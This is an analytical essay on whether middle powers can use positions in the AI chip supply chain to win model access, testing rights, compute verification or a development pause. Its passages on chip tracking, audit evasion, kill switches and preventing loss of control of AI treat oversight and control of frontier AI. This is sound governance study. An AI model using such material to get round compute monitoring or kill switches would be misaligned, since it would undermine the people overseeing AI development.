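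Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, joined both groups, and this alarmed officials in Washington. On 14 August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. It describes signing Pax Silica as a commitment that a country can't combine with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether or when Washington would send it.

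The draft would hold at least 11 of the 35 countries to a declaration they hadn't signed, since Pax Silica had only 24 signatories. It also never names China. Brookings points out that the word "duplicative" could cover a project among allies that is unrelated to China. If Washington applied it that way, countries would have to choose between Pax Silica's benefits and an independent coalition. The declaration isn't binding, so a member could ignore the warning, but it would risk losing American investment or chip licences.

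*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that US allies should be ready to stop supplying chips to the United States and turn to China if they are denied adequate access to American AI. A credible Chinese alternative would improve their bargaining position, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would have to give up the ally that protects them from China or North Korea, so the United States would have good reason to doubt the threat.

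### What governments have agreed so far

Canada was among the most active organisers in the autumn of 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney favours "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries work together on different issues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* links Canada's approach partly to its trade war with the United States and the June cutoff. Canada's diplomacy has produced more announcements than binding commitments:

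| Date in 2026 | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Carney welcomes a proposal to make Canada the EU's first associate member | Speech; the proposal still needs a parliamentary vote |
| 30 October | Canada and the EU launch an "Alliance for the Future" | Joint announcement at a summit |
| Early November | Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visits Berlin | Talks on AI sovereignty and European cooperation |

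Canada and the EU have announced an alliance with the broad aims of affordability, opportunity and sovereignty (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). In a speech to the European Parliament, Carney rejected President Trump's threats over Canada's closer ties with the EU (The Irish Times, *Europe and Canada ‘not fair weather allies’, Carney tells European Parliament*, 2026). Such cooperation may lead to shared research or computing power, but no government involved has publicly promised to withhold an input, or to share the losses, if Washington or Beijing puts pressure on another member. Canada also brings energy and researchers to a coalition, but it does not control a chokepoint in chipmaking.

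Britain has done less, at least in public. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other governments increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. Britain's AI Security Institute gives it expertise that few others have. But the institute's work depends partly on access to American models, and Britain would put that access at risk if it led a bloc that Washington disliked. Leicht names Britain as an ally that Washington might tempt away with data centres and an exemption from export controls.

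*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) suggests that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek international safeguards against losing control of AI, with the support of the United States and China. This may suit Britain better than organising a supplier coalition, because it would bring the leading states together without having to threaten either.

Gideon Rachman doubts the wider project, arguing that smaller countries are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). His argument is strongest for models and cloud services. In chipmaking, the leading states also depend on others, but a coalition would have to act before those states build their own alternatives.

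Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence holds that a state needs a suitable institution to exploit a hub, which is another reason to doubt coalitions. A coalition has only its members' separate licensing offices, and each answers to a government that Washington can approach privately. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also expects shifting groups formed for particular projects rather than a lasting united front, because these countries' interests and values differ too much.

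The EU comes closest to having an institution of this kind. Its 2023 anti-coercion law lets it respond jointly when another country puts economic pressure on a member, including by restricting exports. A qualified majority of member governments must first agree that coercion occurred, so no single government can block a response. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Dutch government could ask other members to use this law, and they would have to decide whether ASML's sales to China are worth a trade conflict with the United States.

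## What leverage could obtain, and how long it would last

Suppliers that act together still have to decide what to ask for. A threat strong enough to win guaranteed access to models might not be enough to win a larger concession, such as a pause in their development. The table lists four aims, starting with the one that requires least of a leading state.

| Aim | Supply position that fits | What compliance looks like | How to check it |
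|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access to models | Data centre sites and power; regular deliveries such as memory | Customers get the same models as those in the leading state, at the same time | Use the models |
| A say in safety rules and testing | Market access, backed by skill at testing | Developers hand over evidence and admit outside testers | Compare the testers' findings with the developers' reports |
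| Verification of what large data centres do | Chip fabrication, packaging and memory | Operators register their chips and report how they use them | Production records, location signals and inspections |
| A slowdown or pause | Most of the chipmaking chain, held jointly | Nobody trains a model above an agreed size | All of the above, plus limits on research |

### Access to new models

Access is the easiest aim to check because users can tell at once when a model disappears. Deciding what access to ask for is harder. In the May 2026 essay *Cut Off*, Leicht expects developers to release new models in stages. American security agencies would get them first, then trusted defenders, then companies that pass identity and security checks, and everyone else some months later. A promise of access therefore has to specify which stage the country joins. According to ORF Middle East, a Singaporean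 minister told parliament that month that his government had no direct access to Mythos and did not assume it would always get new models early.

Leicht expects a shortage of chips to restrict access to frontier models as much as security concerns do. Software companies used to welcome every new customer because another copy cost them almost nothing. But each reply from a frontier model uses computing power, so in a shortage a new foreign customer may displace an American one. A country eases the shortage if it offers a data centre, but makes it slightly worse if it offers only customers.

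Access can also get worse without ending. A developer short of chips might give foreign accounts a weaker model under the same name. A government could check by asking the same 500 test questions through an account at home and one in the United States. If both accounts reached the same model and it answered 80 percent correctly, their scores would rarely differ by more than 5 percentage points.

### A say in rules and testing

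Schwab and colleagues think a middle power can't regulate the creation of a frontier model but may influence what its developer has to demonstrate. Asking developers for evidence suits that position, and they may now be more willing to provide it. In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) describes these evaluators as independent outsiders with access to a company's internal models, logs and communications.

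A country with a good testing institute could ask to supply some of the evaluators. This would be a small concession for a developer that had already agreed to admit them. It would also cover models that the company uses only internally, which a ban on sales can't affect.

Leicht expects developers to ask the US administration for help as soon as a foreign rule becomes a burden. He also argues that open foreign campaigns to constrain American companies have hurt safety policy in the United States, where opponents now dismiss it as European. Both objections seem stronger against a public threat than against a quiet agreement about who tests what.

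### Tracking chips from the factory

Verification is the aim that best matches what non-leading states control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement and divided the work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Supplier states could help most with bringing new chips under monitoring. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that monitoring start with memory production, processor fabrication, packaging and server assembly, along with inputs such as EUV machines. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands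 host much of this production.

Six of the eight proposals include tracking chips from production, seven include a register of their locations and five include reports on their use. A supplier state could write such requirements into its export licences. The factory would store a secret key in each chip and enter its serial number in a register, and the packaging plant and server maker would record where it went next. In the data centre, the chip would regularly prove its location. A trusted server would send it a random number, the chip would sign the number with its key and send it back, and the server would time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

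greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is less than 1,500 kilometres from it. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip cannot be in mainland China.

American legislators proposed something similar in May 2025 to stop smuggling. Their Chip Security Act would let officials choose among location signals, inspections and company statements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster has an interest in the bill, but the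 remark he described is about Nvidia's own product and is more specific than the association's doubts.

A rule can be weak even when the technology behind it is feasible. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would satisfy the text a House committee passed in March, and that an operator who knows the audit date can move the chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. The bill also covers only chips outside the United States, but a non-leading state that wanted to know what frontier developers were doing would care most about chips inside the United States.

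A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing. One way to check is for the developer to save its progress through a training run, so that inspectors can rerun short segments and see whether they get the same result. If the developer has falsified 5 percent of the segments and inspectors pick 60 at random, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. In a run of 1,000 segments, they would repeat only 6 percent of the work.

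Rerunning can't expose work on undeclared chips, and millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips are traced to an owner, but only 15 percent of the total to an identified facility. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The unmonitored share of compute would shrink as new chips came under monitoring. If the world's compute doubled every year, chips made before the rule would provide only an eighth of it after three years. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a large enough hidden stock could train a dangerous model whatever its share of the total.

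Taiwan would also need Nvidia's help, because TSMC manufactures other companies' designs and can't add a security module by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that manufacturers build in licensing and location checks in exchange for access to more markets. That looks more achievable than a threat to stop production, but it would not settle whether Washington would let foreigners see the reports from its military data centres.

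### A slowdown or a pause

Supplier states could slow the growth of compute by withholding machines, memory or finished chips, but developers would keep the chips they had, and better training methods would continue to make those chips more productive. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would therefore need about 3,700 in three years at the lower rate, and less than one at the higher rate. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long a hardware limit would last, and Barnett thinks restraining development for more than a few months would probably require limits on research as well.

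In one possible regime, states would ban training above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and inspect one another. The regime would have to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few, and no state can prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that such a halt doesn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, fabrication and cloud access could enforce it against those that stay out. Non-leading states control much of the fabrication, but American companies design most of the chips and run most of the clouds, so the coalition would almost certainly need the United States.

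Leicht and Singer report that by September 2026 President Trump had rejected the companies' calls for slower development, which nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers had supported in a statement, and Beijing had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's view could change if its own models begin to show catastrophic risks. Pressure from abroad would then be more likely to work, because each leading state would already have begun to doubt the rapid development it was being asked to give up. Until then, a supplier coalition that slowed only one of them would mainly help the other.

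### Forethought's two-stage argument

Forethought looks further ahead, to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It fears that the United States could end up with, for example, 99 percent of world output, leaving its allies dependent on American goodwill. The argument runs as follows:

1. American companies will probably develop superintelligence first, but China has a real chance of winning that race or the industrial expansion after it.
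2. The United States therefore needs its allies' chips, machines, and diplomatic and military support.
3. The allies can demand frontier AI in return, but only if they have somewhere else to go.
4. China is the only other country that could supply it.
5. With access, the allies may keep enough economic and military weight to protect themselves.
6. If they still fall behind, they can use what influence they have left to get superintelligence built so that it refuses to help crush them.

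The first five steps make up stage one and the last is stage two. Forethought thinks success at either stage would be enough.

Whether access would keep the allies strong depends on who gets the gains from AI. Let a be the share that AI companies keep, and b the share of everything else that production needs (factories, workers, expertise, brands) outside the United States. If the AI companies are American, other countries get roughly

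(1 − a) × b

They would receive 53 percent of the gains if AI companies kept 30 percent, but only 15 percent if AI companies kept 80 percent. Both figures assume that b, their share of the remainder, is 75 percent. Competition between developers would keep a, the AI companies' share, low. AI that could run a new American factory without foreign expertise would lower b.

Threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States is harder to defend, and Forethought accepts that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Even if they did consider it, they could hardly use the threat twice, because Chinese engineers could study any EUV machines they received. Beijing would also have no more reason than Washington to share power once it was ahead. A partial version, in which allies use Chinese models alongside American ones, is much more plausible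 but would worry Washington less.

Forethought also worries that the United States might break its word once it no longer needed its allies' chips. It borrows from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the idea that allies should demand "kill switches" on American data centres. In Forethought's version, allies could destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew access, which would be easier if the data centres were in exposed places, such as orbit. Doing so would mean attacking a nuclear power, so Washington would believe the threat only if the allies' survival were at stake. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a milder kill switch, built into the hardware. A chip could require a new digital licence every month and stop working without one. If allies held some of the keys, they could switch off the chips without destroying anything, and switch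 them on again after a settlement. But the United States would have to accept a foreign veto over its most important industry, and hackers would have an obvious target.

Stage two depends on making a deal before anyone has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the United States and China might agree in advance to share power. A state would rather be sure of 20 percent of the world's resources than have a 20 percent chance of all of them, but after winning it has no reason to share. Non-leading states have almost no chance of winning themselves, but they can offer one side a better chance, which is worth nothing to that side once it has won. If allied support would raise the American chance from 50 to 60 percent, the United States would gain by promising its allies anything up to a sixth of what victory was worth, since 60 percent of five-sixths is 50 percent.

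The promise would therefore have to bind the winner, and Forethought doubts that anyone could verify this. Inspectors would have to confirm both how developers trained the AI and that the American government could not retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger one or bomb its data centres. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. A binding promise would also mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might reasonably refuse. In the meantime, Forethought suggests smaller demands, such as published rules for the AI that governments use, and military AI that obeys international law. These are close to the second aim in the table and could begin now.

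### Adoption first

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), also published by the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that middle powers can't decide whether or how companies build frontier AI, but sets a different priority. It recommends that they put their main effort into using AI to improve their working economies and civil services. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* adds that a near-frontier model is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, if people use it.

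Adoption doesn't replace leverage entirely. Leicht and Ball still ask which contracts could guarantee access, and where a country might occupy a valuable bottleneck. Adoption may even weaken a country's position, because customers buy a model when it is worth more to them than they pay. If a country's businesses pay a developer $1 billion a year for work worth $5 billion to them, a cutoff costs the country a net $4 billion, while the developer loses at most $1 billion. Wide adoption does make companies reluctant to cut a country off, as Forethought expects, but the country's own potential loss usually grows faster than the developer's. Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) warns that tying European industry to American developers would lead to further capture. A country that can switch between suppliers reduces this problem and keeps the benefits of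 adoption.

The best argument for putting adoption first is that it benefits a country even if no dispute ever occurs. Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Leicht fears that countries left behind by AI might become desperate enough to restrict chipmaking equipment or sabotage data centres, and in his essay on AI safety he calls using positions in the chip supply chain to halt AI "economically suicidal". Forethought accepts that several strong powers may be more likely to fight, or to race towards dangerous technology, than a single dominant one. Leading states might also attack each other's projects. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks or physical strikes to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. A supplier that had joined one side's chip embargo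 could be drawn into such a conflict.

Even a prosperous country remains exposed if it has no leverage. In his interview with Reed, Leicht suggested that a dominant power might one day want such a country's land or a military base, and that the country could do little about it.

### How leverage decays

A threatened buyer can build its own factories, redesign the product, stockpile, or use AI to do any of these faster. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that American controls may be driving middle powers to escape their dependence, and leading states have the same incentive when others threaten them.

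These defences add up. Let m be what the leading state loses each month without the supply, T the months until a replacement arrives, and s the months that its stocks last. Then

total loss = m × (T − s)

In an invented case, the leading state loses $3 billion for each month without supply (m), a new factory takes 36 months (T) and stocks last six months (s). A cutoff would leave the state without supply for 30 months and cost it $90 billion. If the state had started the factory two years earlier and doubled its stocks, T and s would both be 12 and the cutoff would cost nothing. A supplier that threatens a cutoff and then waits may therefore lose its leverage even while its sales continue.

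AI could shorten T, but it probably wouldn't speed up every part equally. Suppose half of the 36 months is engineering and half is construction. If AI makes the engineering four times faster, the total falls to 22.5 months. Even if the engineering took no time, construction would take 18 months. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that the leading states will still find it worthwhile to buy from others while they concentrate on AI. He is responding to a common expectation that AI will strengthen American and Chinese industry until middle powers have no niche left. He nevertheless advises governments to negotiate early, because he expects the terms to get worse.

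The following schedules, which companies and journalists gave between 2020 and early 2026, suggest how long T is today:

| Supply | Replacement | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | A Chinese prototype | Reuters, December 2025: produced EUV light but no chips; official goal 2028, insiders expected 2030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC's factories in Arizona | First one announced in May 2020, volume production in late 2024; second due in 2027 |
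| Advanced packaging | Amkor's plant in Arizona | Work began in October 2025; production due in early 2028 |
| Memory | Micron's factories in Idaho and New York | First Idaho wafers due in mid-2027; New York supply from about 2030 |
| High-bandwidth memory packaging | SK Hynix's plant in Indiana | Production due in the second half of 2028 |

EUV lithography would probably take the longest to replace. ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use them in volume until 2019. At that pace, China's 2025 prototype would lead to volume production around 2038. A follower can go faster because it knows the method works and can hire experienced engineers, so China could produce some working chips by 2030. Making hundreds of dependable machines is much harder, and Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. The United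 States has no EUV project as far along as China's, but it has less reason to start one while ASML keeps delivering.

Leverage from fabrication will decay sooner, but only in part. About four and a half years passed between TSMC's announcement of its first Arizona factory and volume production there. TSMC has said that about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity will eventually be in Arizona, which would leave most of the rest in Taiwan. The Indiana memory plant will only do packaging, so it would still depend on chips from South Korea.

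The United States is likely to remain dependent on foreign suppliers for these goods until at least 2030. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the leading powers will keep depending on others even as their advantage over middle powers grows. That growing advantage may end the suppliers' leverage before new factories can replace what they supply. If AI makes a leading state strong enough to retaliate with little harm to itself, its need for foreign memory will no longer protect the supplier. A summary of Leicht's conversation with podcast host Danny Buerkli puts the time left to act at perhaps a few years rather than decades.

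### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie paper written with Phillips-Robins and Tawil, argues that the right strategy depends on how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. These two variables give four scenarios. The paper describes Chokepoint World as one with fast progress and a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest this arrangement:

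| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Faster progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, more compute makes models dramatically better, and developers learn to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. American models pull far ahead of Chinese ones, and security agencies push to keep the best models for themselves. The paper describes the June 2026 restrictions as an early sign of this. When the best models have only a small advantage over the rest, how well a country uses AI matters more than whose model it uses.

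The speed of progress and the size of the lead can move together, since heavy spending on compute may increase both. The world may also shift from one scenario to another, so the paper looks for strategies that work in several scenarios. It concludes that leverage at a supply chain chokepoint is valuable in "almost every technological future", and most valuable where AI poses the greatest threat to middle powers.

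The Dutch and Taiwanese cases suggest that a key position in the supply chain is clearly worth having but hard to use as leverage. ASML has earned the Netherlands a great deal of money and a place in negotiations that few countries of its size get. But it also drew American pressure, and the Dutch government has not publicly used it to demand anything new. Taiwan's chip industry gives it some protection against attack, known as its "silicon shield", but the only country it has openly threatened with chip restrictions is South Africa, a tiny customer. The United States has responded to its own dependence on Taiwanese chips by asking for factories in Arizona.

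Most of that record comes from years when progress was slower or the premium smaller than in Chokepoint World, so it can't refute the claim about that scenario. Losing access to AI would be a far greater threat there than losing some exports to China, so governments might take risks they have so far avoided. But the large premium would also make it more painful for them if Washington withheld models in retaliation. A ban on new EUV machines also works slowly, and if AI is progressing fast, the contest could be over before the ban did much harm. South Korea and Taiwan could apply pressure faster, but they depend most on American protection.

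Most non-leading states have no such position, and the paper's advice to find one may come too late for them. The paper cites Taiwan's early investment in semiconductors as a bet that succeeded, but TSMC, which opened in 1987, took about three decades to overtake Intel in the most advanced chips.
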